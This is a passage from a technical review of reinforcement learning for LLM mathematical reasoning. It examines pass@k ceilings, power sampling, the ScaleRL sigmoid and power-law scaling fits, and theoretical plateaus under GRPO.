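For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovers about 86% of the gain from GRPO, and lowering the temperature alone recovers more than half. Phi-3.5-mini barely improved under GRPO, so its row mostly shows that the RL run was weak. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling beat GRPO for all three models, but the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics.

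Power sampling uses no information about which answers are correct, so its gains must come from probabilities already in the starting model. This makes it the cleanest evidence that a good part of the benefit of a short RL run is reweighting. But sharpening works only where the model already tends to give correct answers higher probability than wrong ones. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 50% and the right one 30%, raising both to the fourth power and renormalizing cuts the right answer to about 11%, whereas an RL reward would raise it. Karan and Du did not test power sampling on problems that their starting models almost always fail.

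Single-attempt accuracy is still well below the sampling ceiling. Power sampling raises Qwen2.5-7B to 70.6% on MATH500, but Yue and colleagues found that the same model solves 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts. On their held-out Omni-MATH problems, six RL algorithms raised pass@1 to between 24% and 28%, while the starting model's pass@256 was 69%. Even if RL could only reweight solutions the model can already produce, and could do so separately for each problem, pass@1 could rise another 40 points before reaching that ceiling. Continued improvement on such a benchmark during a long run is therefore compatible with the reweighting account.

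### Why pass@256 falls, and recipes that stop it

RL-trained models give less varied answers, which lowers pass@k at large k regardless of what the model has learned. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the gap. However, random token choices are a crude substitute for varied approaches, and a model that has stopped using a method may not return to it at a higher temperature.

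*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the starting model solves only rarely. In its two-mode model, training can reinforce a common wrong approach until it dominates, before any rollout contains a rare correct one. Problems that the starting model never solves add little to the loss, and easy problems are not at risk.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that RL makes a model's answers more uniform by continuing to train on problems it can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its success rate is probably around 12.5%, and at that rate 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. Further training on the problem can raise pass@1 but can't meaningfully raise pass@256. In their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training from the 5th to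 the 20th pass over the data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then followed the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solved, so the total fell. Chance accounts for part of these changes. A problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 attempts and a 23% chance of being solved in the next, even if the model has not changed.

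Their training experiment is harder to explain as noise. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. When they used only problems with more successes, it fell. GRPO would learn nothing from groups of eight failures, but here each wrong answer earned a reward of −1, so the updates pushed the model away from the wrong answers it had sampled. Some of the probability taken from those answers evidently went to correct ones. That refutes the idea that the starting model's pass@256 is a hard limit for RL, but moving probability from common failures to rare successes is still reweighting.

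The full method, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues call Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model already solves often. The table compares pass@256 after this training and after plain policy gradient.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Plain policy gradient | Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
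| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Boundary Gating also raised pass@1 by 9 to 13 points on the first three benchmarks and by 2.5 on AIME 2025. The drop in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues saw therefore comes from the training recipe, and developers can avoid it. The evidence that RL passed the starting model's sampling ceiling is weaker, because the two models' pass@256 scores are nearly the same on three benchmarks and the 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems.

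*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claims a larger shift. In each of three training rounds, the model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, and the problems are grouped by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model writes worked solutions for 20 to 43 problems near the model's limit, and the model trains on those solutions. GRPO then continues on a range of problems that includes hard cases and enough solvable ones.

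Across five starting models and three benchmarks, training with the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, the curriculum-trained models solved 226, but they no longer solved about 38 problems that the starting models could solve. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct had the biggest gain on MATH500, from 73.6% to 88.0%, while ordinary RL reduced its score to 55.4%.

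The study does not include a comparison model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so RL's share of the gain is unknown. Learning from a teacher can raise the whole curve without RL. In tests by Yue and colleagues, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than its starting model at every k.

Some of the curriculum study's numbers should also be treated with caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, one table gives a pass@256 of 63.3% after the curriculum, while another gives 53.3%, the same as before training. The starting scores on a single attempt are also strangely low. Qwen2.5-7B gets 17.7% on MATH500, against 34.5% in the study by Yue and colleagues and 49.8% in that of Karan and Du. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning, gets 15.2%. These scores suggest that the test cut long answers short or failed to recognise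 correct ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any box in the output raised their starting model's scores on every benchmark. Part of the curriculum's gain may therefore come from teaching models to finish and present answers that they could already work out.

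## The 100,000 GPU-hour run and its fitted sigmoid

Yue and colleagues tracked a run of only 450 steps. Khatri and colleagues trained for up to 7,400 steps and fitted a formula to the learning curves so they could forecast how a long run would end from its early results. They released the work in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, 100,000 of them in a single run.

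### The models and the problems

The 100,000-GPU-hour run trained a model with 8 billion parameters. A shorter run, of 7,100 steps and about 50,000 GPU-hours, trained Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters on each token.

Before RL, the team fine-tuned the pretrained models on a curated mix of reasoning traces (solutions with the reasoning written out) for about 32 billion tokens in all. Anything a model learned from those traces was in place before RL began. Most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had no such fine-tuning, so a ceiling "set before RL" means something different in the two studies.

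The training problems came from Polaris-53K, a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The 1,000 held-out problems used to measure pass rates were drawn at random from the same set, so they resemble the training problems. The longest run produced only about 75 evaluations for fitting the sigmoid.

That run used 2,048 rollouts per step, or 128 problems if each still got 16 rollouts. At that rate, 7,400 steps are about 18 passes through the training set, or nearly 300 rollouts per problem. Because the recipe drops problems once the model learns to solve them, the hard ones would have received more rollouts.

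Khatri and colleagues' recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods. They chose these by running many shorter experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model, typically 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and then testing the combination for 16,000 GPU-hours.

### The formula and its parameters

The formula is a sigmoid, a curve that looks like a stretched S when compute is on a logarithmic axis:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

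C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R is the pass rate at that point. R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the fitted asymptote, so A − R₀ is the total gain from RL that the formula predicts with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

For the longest run, the fit gives A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and Cmid of about 10,900 GPU-hours. When C equals Cmid, the bracket is 1 + 1, so the model has made half of its total fitted gain, whatever the value of B. At twice Cmid, (1/2)^1.7 is about 0.31, so the model has made 1/1.31, or about 76%, of that gain. At ten times Cmid, (1/10)^1.7 is about 0.02, and the share rises to about 98%.

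| Compute (GPU-hours) | Multiple of Cmid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5,450 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 10,900 | 1 | 50% |
| 21,800 | 2 | 76% |
| 50,000 | 4.6 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 9.2 | 98% |

The team normally leaves the first 1,500 or so GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems in the standard setup, out of the fit. The formula does not cover this stretch because the pass rate climbs fast and almost in a straight line. The less stable recipes also often flattened early for a while and then resumed climbing, so a ceiling fitted to that early stretch would have been too low.

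### Forecasting the second half of the run

The team fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the 8-billion-parameter run and extended it to 100,000. The later points lay close to the curve. The forecasts also held for Scout, with the curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked up to 45,000, and for the shorter ScaleRL runs, with curves fitted up to 8,000 and checked up to 16,000.

The longest run was an easier test of the fitted curve than the doubling of compute suggests. By 50,000 GPU-hours the curve had made 93% of its total gain, and the second 50,000 could add only about another 5%, which would be 3 percentage points even if the starting pass rate had been zero. The pass rate changed very little over those hours, as the curve predicted.

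Scout is a harder test because somewhat more of its gain was left to predict. With its published parameters (A = 0.710, B = 1.65, Cmid = 4,242), the fitted curve reaches about 90% of its total gain at 16,000 hours and 98% at 45,000, nearly three times the compute.

These checks make it hard to dismiss the plateau as an artefact of stopping early, because a pass rate rising steadily with the logarithm of compute would have kept rising, but this one flattened. However, the checks cover only a doubling and a near-tripling of compute, while a claim about the pass rate with unlimited compute extends to every tenfold increase after that.

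### How much of the ceiling comes from the formula

Anyone who fits a sigmoid gets a ceiling, because the formula has one built in. Khatri and colleagues also tried the power law that researchers normally fit to pretraining curves:

R = A − D/C^B

The power law gives an estimated ceiling of A = 1.0 when fitted to the longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. It gives 0.74 when fitted between 5,000 and 50,000. The sigmoid gives 0.645 on both ranges. Within the first half of the run, the choice of formula and starting point therefore changed the estimated ceiling by up to 35.5 percentage points.

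The two formulas nearly match late in a run. When C is much larger than Cmid, the term (Cmid/C)^B is small, and 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x for small x. The sigmoid is then approximately A − (A − R₀)·Cmid^B/C^B, which is the power law with D = (A − R₀)·Cmid^B. Earlier in the run, the sigmoid starts slowly and then rises steeply, which the power law cannot reproduce. Fitting the power law to those early points makes its estimated ceiling too high. Khatri and colleagues found that it recovered the right asymptote when they fitted it only to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

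To see how well the second half of the run separates the formulas, we can assume a starting pass rate of 35% (an invented figure) and draw the two power laws through the sigmoid's values at Cmid and at 50,000 hours.

| Curve | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, A = 0.645 | 62.4% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Power law, A = 0.74 | 62.4% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 74% |
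| Power law, A = 1.0 | 62.4% | 67.1% | 78.8% | 100% |

At 100,000 GPU-hours, the fitted sigmoid and the curve with an asymptote of 1.0 are 2 to 3 points apart. With 16,000 answers per evaluation, the standard error is at most 0.4 points, so that gap would be visible. The measured curve levelled off near 0.65 and followed the sigmoid. Khatri and colleagues therefore have good evidence for rejecting an asymptote of 1.0 for this run, but only because they ran the second 50,000 GPU-hours.

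This experiment could not distinguish a slow enough rise in the pass rate from a plateau. For example, a pass rate that rose by one point with every tenfold increase in compute would gain only 0.3 points between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. The fitted asymptote varied by up to 1.5 points either way across three repeat runs of the standard recipe, from which the team derived an error margin of 0.02 (2 points).

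Fitting the sigmoid to the whole run, from 0 to 100,000 hours, raises A from 0.645 to 0.655 and lowers B from 1.70 to 1.56, which describes a slightly higher ceiling and a slower approach to it. Including the early hours does not explain the increase in A, because a fit from 0 to 50,000 hours still gives 0.645. The increase is half the error margin, so it may well be noise.

The fitting procedure also limits the results it can return. The team tried every asymptote A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and values of the midpoint Cmid from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours, and found the best B for each pair. The procedure could not have returned a higher asymptote or a later midpoint, whatever the data looked like. None of the published values is at the edge of these ranges (Scout's asymptote of 0.710 comes closest), so the limits probably did not affect these fits. They would matter to anyone using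 the method on a model still far from its plateau.

Other researchers who have used the same curve are more cautious about its asymptote. Shen and colleagues argue that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably without runs long enough to reach it, and they fit a log-linear approximation to their chess models instead. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same sigmoid to the share of training problems that a model learning to prove theorems has solved at least once. That share can never fall, and it behaves more like pass@k than pass@1. Removing the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, or a random half of it, changed the fitted asymptote by only 1.1%. Even so, the paper uses the asymptote as an additional metric alongside long-run results, because nobody can observe the true one.

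The sigmoid fit to the long run was also stable when its starting point moved. That kind of stability is reassuring about noise, but it gives little reason to choose a sigmoid, which always levels off, over another formula. A good fit also doesn't identify the mechanism, since Cheng and colleagues derive a similar curve from a model in which RL only selects among strategies.

### What moves the asymptote

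The sigmoid's fitted asymptote, A, varies considerably when only the training method changes, so it cannot be the limit of what the model can do. Some of this variation is unrelated to reasoning.

Number precision is the clearest case. Large RL setups use separate processors to generate rollouts and to update the model, and this one used 64 GPUs for the first job and 16 for the second. The two sets run different software, which computes slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update uses the ratio of the training-side probability to the generation-side probability, so small rounding errors affect it directly. Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by switching the model's last layer to 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) on both sides, and the fitted asymptote rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model and problems. A researcher who had only the lower curve could have mistaken 52%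 for the limit of the model's ability, when a numerical fault was holding the run back.

The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, matters too. The baseline used the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. This loss clips the probability ratio, so a token in a correct rollout stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes the limit. ScaleRL's loss, CISPO, caps the ratio but uses it only as a weight, so every such token still contributes. CISPO and a third loss, GSPO, both gave a much higher asymptote than DAPO. Increasing DAPO's upper clipping limit first raised the asymptote and then lowered it, while the same setting had little effect on CISPO.

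These comparisons rest on fairly short runs. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many rollouts hit the length limit, and some improved variants lasted to 5,000 or 7,000. Their asymptotes are therefore extrapolated from runs that could not have continued much further.

Individual choices had little effect on the asymptote once they were combined. In a set of 16,000-GPU-hour experiments, Khatri and colleagues started from ScaleRL and returned one choice at a time to its baseline setting. The asymptotes all agreed within the 0.02 margin. Neither removing the precision fix, which had added 9 points to the baseline, nor going back to the DAPO loss made much difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The choices still affected speed. With a common asymptote imposed on all the runs, B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 with the DAPO loss. Khatri and colleagues keep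 the apparently redundant choices in case they help in other settings, and a test on Scout supports this decision, because the precision fix did improve the results there.

Other changes to the full recipe still raised the asymptote, which makes it harder to interpret this convergence as recipes reaching a limit of the model itself.

| Run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL: 768 rollouts per step, 16 per problem, about 14,000 tokens each | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
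| 512 rollouts per step | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| 32,000-token rollouts | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| 8 rollouts per problem, more problems | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 |
| 32 rollouts per problem, fewer problems | 2,936 | 2.07 | 0.595 |
| Joint training on mathematics and code, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

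Larger batches and longer rollouts each added 3.5 points, more than the error margin, but the study reports no run that combined the two. Changing how a fixed batch was divided between problems and rollouts per problem made no consistent difference. Model size made the largest difference, and Scout overtook the smaller model's results after a sixth of the compute.

The extra points take a lot of compute. At about 11,300 GPU-hours, the fitted curve for 32,000-token rollouts has made half its gain, while the standard curve has made 95% of its own. Someone comparing the two at that point would choose the recipe with the lower ceiling. Fitting a sigmoid is useful because it can help avoid this mistake. The team wrote in large type on its conference slides, "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!"

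Khatri and colleagues write "fixed model and training data" under their equation, so the asymptote A depends on the model, the data and the recipe together. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter post on the paper, similarly describes such laws as more useful for comparing design choices than for revealing anything fundamental about models. It adds that the study leaves the effects of different data and starting models largely untested. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that a higher score after more training may mean a higher ceiling, faster progress towards the same ceiling or a changed measurement. Even telling the first two apart depends on what else is in the recipe, since the precision fix appeared to change the ceiling in the baseline but to do almost nothing in the full recipe.

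### Other reasons for a curve to flatten

Some plateaus come from the length limit on rollouts. The standard setup allowed about 12,000 tokens for reasoning and about 2,000 for the final solution. When the reasoning ran too long, the program inserted a notice that time was up, and the model had to answer with whatever it had. A model that needs 20,000 tokens to work through a problem will seldom solve it under that limit, however long RL continues. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens raised the asymptote, which suggests that the shorter limit accounted for at least part of the lower plateau.

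Rollouts that overrun the whole budget before giving an answer also harm training. At 768 rollouts per step, runs in which 10% to 15% of rollouts overran usually became unstable, and their pass rates fell without recovering. This happened to the team's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe after 6,000 GPU-hours. ScaleRL kept the share of overrunning rollouts below 5% for over 90% of training, and on Scout the share never reached 2%. Runs with the unstable recipes do not reach their fitted asymptotes.

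Faulty reference answers can lower a plateau too. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined roughly 15,000 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 on which Polaris-53K partly draws. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer it could find to each problem and concluded that 9.0% of the references were incomplete, typically because a problem had several right answers and the reference gave only one. The checker also failed to recognize that some expressions were equal. Together, these errors meant that 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were right.

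Those shares overstate the problem for the dataset as a whole, because Zhu and Kang looked only at answers that disagreed with the reference, where faulty references are more common. Faulty references also could not explain most of the long run's plateau, since 35.5% of attempts fail at a 64.5% pass rate and only a very bad dataset could account for most of those failures. They could plausibly account for a few points, which is as large as the difference between many of the recipes.

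Wrong references harm training as well as scoring. When Zhu and Kang gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrong references for 10% of its training problems, its accuracy ended 1.5 points below that of a model trained on clean ones. With wrong references throughout, the gap was 9.8 points. Wrong references also reduced the share of problems that the model could solve in several attempts, to as much as 6.1 points below the starting model, while clean references increased it. When half the references were wrong, switching to any of five more complex RL algorithms did not repair the damage, so a more sophisticated method does not overcome a plateau caused by the data.

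A training set can also run out of useful problems. An, Xie and colleagues, who built the Polaris set, had two distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters answer each DeepScaleR problem eight times. Most problems were answered correctly either all eight times or never. A model can't learn from either kind with GRPO, so few of the problems were useful even before training began. When they trained the models on the set, the smaller one improved a lot. The larger one soon had an average reward above 0.7 and then barely improved, which they took as a sign that the problems were too easy for it.

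Polaris-53K was designed to match problem difficulty to the model, but the problems a model finds hard change as it trains. After 18 passes, an 8-billion-parameter model has presumably mastered many problems and still fails others every time, leaving fewer it can learn from than at the start. Khatri and colleagues did not test whether fresh or harder problems would have led to further gains. Without that test, their plateau could come from the dataset as easily as from the model.

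The choice of test matters as much. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early even though the pass rate on held-out Polaris problems was still rising. A sigmoid fitted to the Polaris scores did not predict this plateau. Larger batches removed the early plateau, and in the 100,000 GPU-hour run, scores on AIME 2024 rose in step with the Polaris scores. Khatri and colleagues chose the Polaris validation set because it gives smooth, predictable curves, and they leave open how far gains on it carry over to other problems. A ceiling on Polaris problems is therefore a poor guide to the model's ceiling on mathematics in general.

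### The plateau and the three ceilings

The run gives good evidence that the pass rate levels off at a fitted asymptote of around 65% for this model, this dataset and the ScaleRL recipe with large batches. It stayed within a point or two of that level as the compute doubled. The asymptote is specific to that combination, and several ordinary changes to the recipe shift it.

The best-mode ceiling fits some of these results. RL cannot reinforce individual solutions to held-out problems, because the model never trains on those problems. Only general habits can carry over, and a model that had fully adopted its best habits would level off in much this way. If the ScaleRL variants all ended up at the same best mode, that would also explain why their asymptotes agree.

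Bigger batches raised the asymptote from 0.610 to 0.645 with the same model and training problems, so the standard recipe cannot already have reached a best-mode ceiling. Small, noisy batches may have trapped the model in a slightly inferior mode, but then 0.645 is only a lower bound on the ceiling, and another recipe might raise the asymptote further. The rise with longer rollouts is easier to reconcile with such a ceiling, because any mode that benefits from more reasoning will pass more often when the model has room to reason. The study did not sort the model's answers into strategies or measure the success rate of each, so no one can say how close the model came to always using its best one.

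Khatri and colleagues report no pass@k for their fine-tuned starting model, so the study gives no direct evidence of its sampling ceiling. Results from Yue and colleagues suggest where it might lie. Before any RL, their Qwen model solved 10% of held-out olympiad problems in one attempt and 69% within 256. If Khatri and colleagues' starting model had even a modest version of that gap, it could already solve well over 65% of the Polaris problems in a few hundred attempts. The plateau would then lie below the sampling ceiling, and RL would have stopped improving the model before making full use of solutions it could already produce. The reweighting account would allow further gains, and the limit would be how well the recipe transfers habits from one problem to the next.

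If the starting model solved fewer than 65% of the problems even with heavy sampling, the run would be strong evidence against the reweighting account. Drawing 256 answers to each of the 1,000 validation problems would take 256,000 rollouts, as many as 333 standard training steps. At the team's usual rate of about 1,500 GPU-hours per 1,000 steps, that is about 500 GPU-hours, or half a percent of the long run's total.

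## A power law across model sizes and a law with a built-in plateau

Khatri and colleagues mostly trained a single 8-billion-parameter model and fitted a curve with a ceiling. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve without one, using GRPO runs on seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions and repeated each configuration three times.

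The training set held a little over 50,000 mathematics problems, sorted from easy to hard by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them. The test set was another 500 problems from the same source. Each run went through the training set once, using 512 problems per step, so it lasted about 100 steps.

### Failures that fall as a power of compute

The fitted law is

log L = E(N) − k(N) · log C

L is the failure rate, the share of test problems that the model gets wrong in one attempt (1 − pass@1). C is the RL compute used so far, in FLOPs, and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the height of the line for a model of that size, and k(N) sets how steeply it falls. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. Tan and colleagues call this relationship log-linear, but it differs from the log-linear law in which each tenfold increase adds the same number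 of points.

The slope depends on model size through a second formula:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N)

Kmax is the slope an infinitely large model would have, and N₀ is the model size at which the slope reaches half of Kmax. For the pretrained models, the fit to early training steps gives Kmax = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters. The table shows what these values imply.

| Parameters | Slope k | Failures removed by ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve failures | pass@1 after RL |
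|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | about 10⁶¹ times | 7.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 2.5 million times | 33.8% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 1,400 times | 54.0% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 430 times | 60.7% |
| Unlimited | 0.135 | 27% | 170 times | – |

Larger models start higher and learn faster, but the gain in learning speed shrinks as models grow. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raises the slope by 48%, while going from 32 to 72 billion raises it by only 19%. At equal compute, the 32-billion model led the 72-billion one early on because each step used less compute, so it could take more steps. Tan and colleagues call the levelling off in learning speed "saturation". It limits how fast RL can reduce failures but not how few failures can remain.

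Nobody has observed Kmax itself, since the largest model in the series has 72 billion parameters. Estimates of N₀ for the Qwen models range from 11.5 to 28.3 billion, depending on the version and the fitting method. The same formulas also fit Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the optimisation process, rather than the particular model, governs the dynamics. But Llama's Kmax is between 0.074 and 0.091, well below Qwen's, so the starting model still matters a good deal to how quickly RL improves performance.

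### Extending the line to a perfect score

Take the 72-billion-parameter pretrained model, which fails 39.3% of the test problems at the end of its run. With k = 0.114, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies failures by about 0.77. Ten times the compute would give a pass rate of 69.8%, a hundred times would give 76.8%, and a thousand times 82.1%. A pass rate of 99% would take about 10¹⁴ times the compute. No developer could afford that, but the formula contains no ceiling short of 100%. (The paper's table of run-to-run variation lists a higher failure rate for this model, 43.6%. Starting there lowers all these pass rates but leaves the proportions unchanged.)

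The law has no ceiling because of the formula chosen. A falling straight line on logarithmic axes never levels off, whereas a sigmoid always does, and neither behaviour is a finding until someone trains for long enough to check it. The failure rate can't reach zero anyway on a test with some wrong reference answers. The law also fails when C is close to zero, because it predicts that L grows without limit, whereas a model that has had no RL has a failure rate below 100%.

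Tan and colleagues provide the best evidence for this themselves. In an appendix, they fit the same runs with a different formula:

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α + λ(N) / (1 + (D/D₀)^β)

D is the number of training problems, which is proportional to compute for a given model. The first two terms set a floor on the failure rate, one for noise in the task and one for the model's limited size. λ is the most that RL can reduce the failure rate, and D₀ is the number of problems needed to achieve half that reduction. The exponents α and β set the shape, and N₀ is a different constant from the one in the slope formula. For any one model, this is Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid turned upside down, with a floor of 1 − A.

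The published coefficients put an upper bound on the ceiling this version implies. For the 72-billion-parameter model, λ is 30.8 percentage points and D₀ is about 5,900 problems. The run used about nine times that many, so fewer than half of the 30.8 points can have remained at the end. Subtracting 15.4 from the final failure rate of 39.3% leaves a floor of at least 23.9%, and so a ceiling of at most about 76% (or about 72% with the 43.6% figure). The power law passes that level within a hundredfold increase in compute and continues to rise.

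Both formulas fit the existing data with R² values (the share of variation a fit explains) above 0.99. On logarithmic axes, the S-shaped curve is flat at both ends and steepest near its midpoint, and Tan and colleagues interpret k(N) as approximating that steepest slope. On this reading, the power law is roughly the tangent to an S-curve during what they call the "rapid performance ascent". They also describe their final models as trained "to convergence", although a model that followed a power law would never converge.

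A power law without a ceiling would not refute the reweighting account either, because amplifying solutions the model already has can produce such a power law when the starting success rates have a long tail of very small values.

### How far the predictions reached

Tan and colleagues tested the law in two directions. They first fitted models of up to 32 billion parameters and predicted the slope of the 72-billion model, which is 2.25 times as large. For the pretrained version, the predicted slope works out to 0.122, compared with 0.114 from the fit to early training steps. For the instruction-tuned version, both methods give 0.103. This is a good result for a two-parameter formula, but it covers only the slope. The paper gives no formula for E(N), the height of the line.

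For the second test, they fitted the early steps of each run and forecast the rest. With the S-shaped version, they used the first 30 steps to predict a run of about 100, roughly 3.4 times as long. The forecasts matched in both cases, but the range is short. Over another 3.4-fold increase in steps, a slope of 0.114 lowers the failure rate of the 72-billion-parameter model by only about 5 percentage points, and a slowly bending curve could produce nearly the same drop.

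Tan and colleagues tested whether a limited supply of problems could make gains level off during a run. Using the 7-billion-parameter models, they kept the total number of training examples fixed and drew them from smaller and smaller subsets, repeating each subset up to 100 times. Repeating a subset 25 times did no significant harm, and at that rate a 100-step run needs only about 2,000 distinct problems. With 100 repetitions, when the subset was about the size of one batch, the model overfitted.

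If 2,000 problems do as well as 50,000, most of the gain on the test must come from general habits that a model can learn from a small sample. This fits the transfer results, in which scores rose on other mathematics benchmarks, hardly moved on programming and science, and fell for some larger models on logic puzzles. The habits could be new, or RL could have made old ones more frequent, and the experiment doesn't show which. It also doesn't rule out data exhaustion as a cause of Khatri and colleagues' plateau, because a run of 100 steps ends long before a model has mastered most of what it can learn from a problem set.

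### A plateau derived from the dynamics of GRPO

A second line of work starts from the training algorithm and derives a plateau. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed GRPO with the KL term. His idealised version drops clipping and assumes that every update finds the best possible model for its objective. The success rate p on a given problem then changes at each iteration according to

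new odds of success = starting odds × exp( 1 / (β · √(p(1 − p))) )

The odds are p/(1 − p), the starting odds are those of the model before RL, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The full formula adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. If the success rate converges, it converges to a fixed point, which is a value of p that the update leaves unchanged. Mroueh proves that any fixed point lies above the starting success rate.

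The plateau therefore depends on the starting model, and a starting rate of exactly zero stays at zero. This is the reweighting account written as an equation. Each iteration multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers to a problem by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another, so it cannot produce answers that had zero probability in the starting model.

Since √(p(1 − p)) is never more than 0.5, the multiplier on the odds of success is at least exp(2/β). With β = 0.1, the value in Mroueh's experiment, that is about 485 million. A problem that the starting model solves once in a million attempts would reach a success rate of at least 99.8%, and repeating the update would take it to almost exactly 100%. With a penalty this weak, the theoretical ceiling is close to 100% on all but the problems that the starting model is extraordinarily unlikely to solve.

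Mroueh's measured run ended far lower. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for one pass, and its average success rate on the test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate barely changed on problems the model had failed in all 50 attempts before training, which he reads as agreement with the theory. But zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, and the formula predicts a rise from that rate to almost 100%. More likely, the rate barely changed because one pass of small gradient steps fell far short of the ideal optimum. The model also never trained on the test problems, and the theory treats every problem separately.

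Ghosh and colleagues take the existence of a fixed point from this work and describe how a run approaches it. Treating the average reward as a full summary of the model's state, and writing e for its distance from the plateau, they derive the equation of a weight on a damped spring:

m·e″ + c·e′ + K·e = noise

The primes mark rates of change over time. The optimiser's momentum supplies the inertia m, and training on answers from a slightly outdated model reduces the damping c. The stiffness K, which pulls the reward towards the plateau, is proportional to the KL weight. The group size affects only the noise. When damping dominates, the average curve becomes a single exponential:

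R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀) · exp(−λt)

R₀ is the starting reward, R∞ is the plateau and λ = K/c. *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had already fitted exponential saturation to runs on four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The derivation explains that shape but does not predict the height of the plateau, R∞, which Ghosh and colleagues estimate from each reward curve. With their KL weight of 0.005, Mroueh's formula would put the fixed point at almost 100%, so if a run levels off well below that, something else has probably stopped it.

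The plateau may arise because fewer problems contribute to the update as training continues. A problem stops contributing when every rollout on it earns the same reward, and Ghosh and colleagues found that the share of such problems kept growing during training, most of all in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. They point out that a reward curve looks equally flat whether the model has reached its fixed point or has run out of problems with mixed results.

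They tested the theory on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using two passes over GSM8K, groups of 4 and 16 rollouts, and two random seeds. A single exponential climbs fastest at the start, but the training curves rose slowly at first, so they fitted a version that keeps the inertia. As the theory predicts, the average training curves for the two group sizes were close. Transfer results differed more between group sizes. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat scored 40.3% after training with groups of 4 and 30.8% with groups of 16, a gap much larger than the variation between seeds.

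The more distinctive prediction is that rewards will oscillate if training uses outdated answers for too long. The only confirmation comes from a simulated problem with eight possible answers, where the central assumption holds exactly. The language-model runs used a learning rate too low to produce oscillation.

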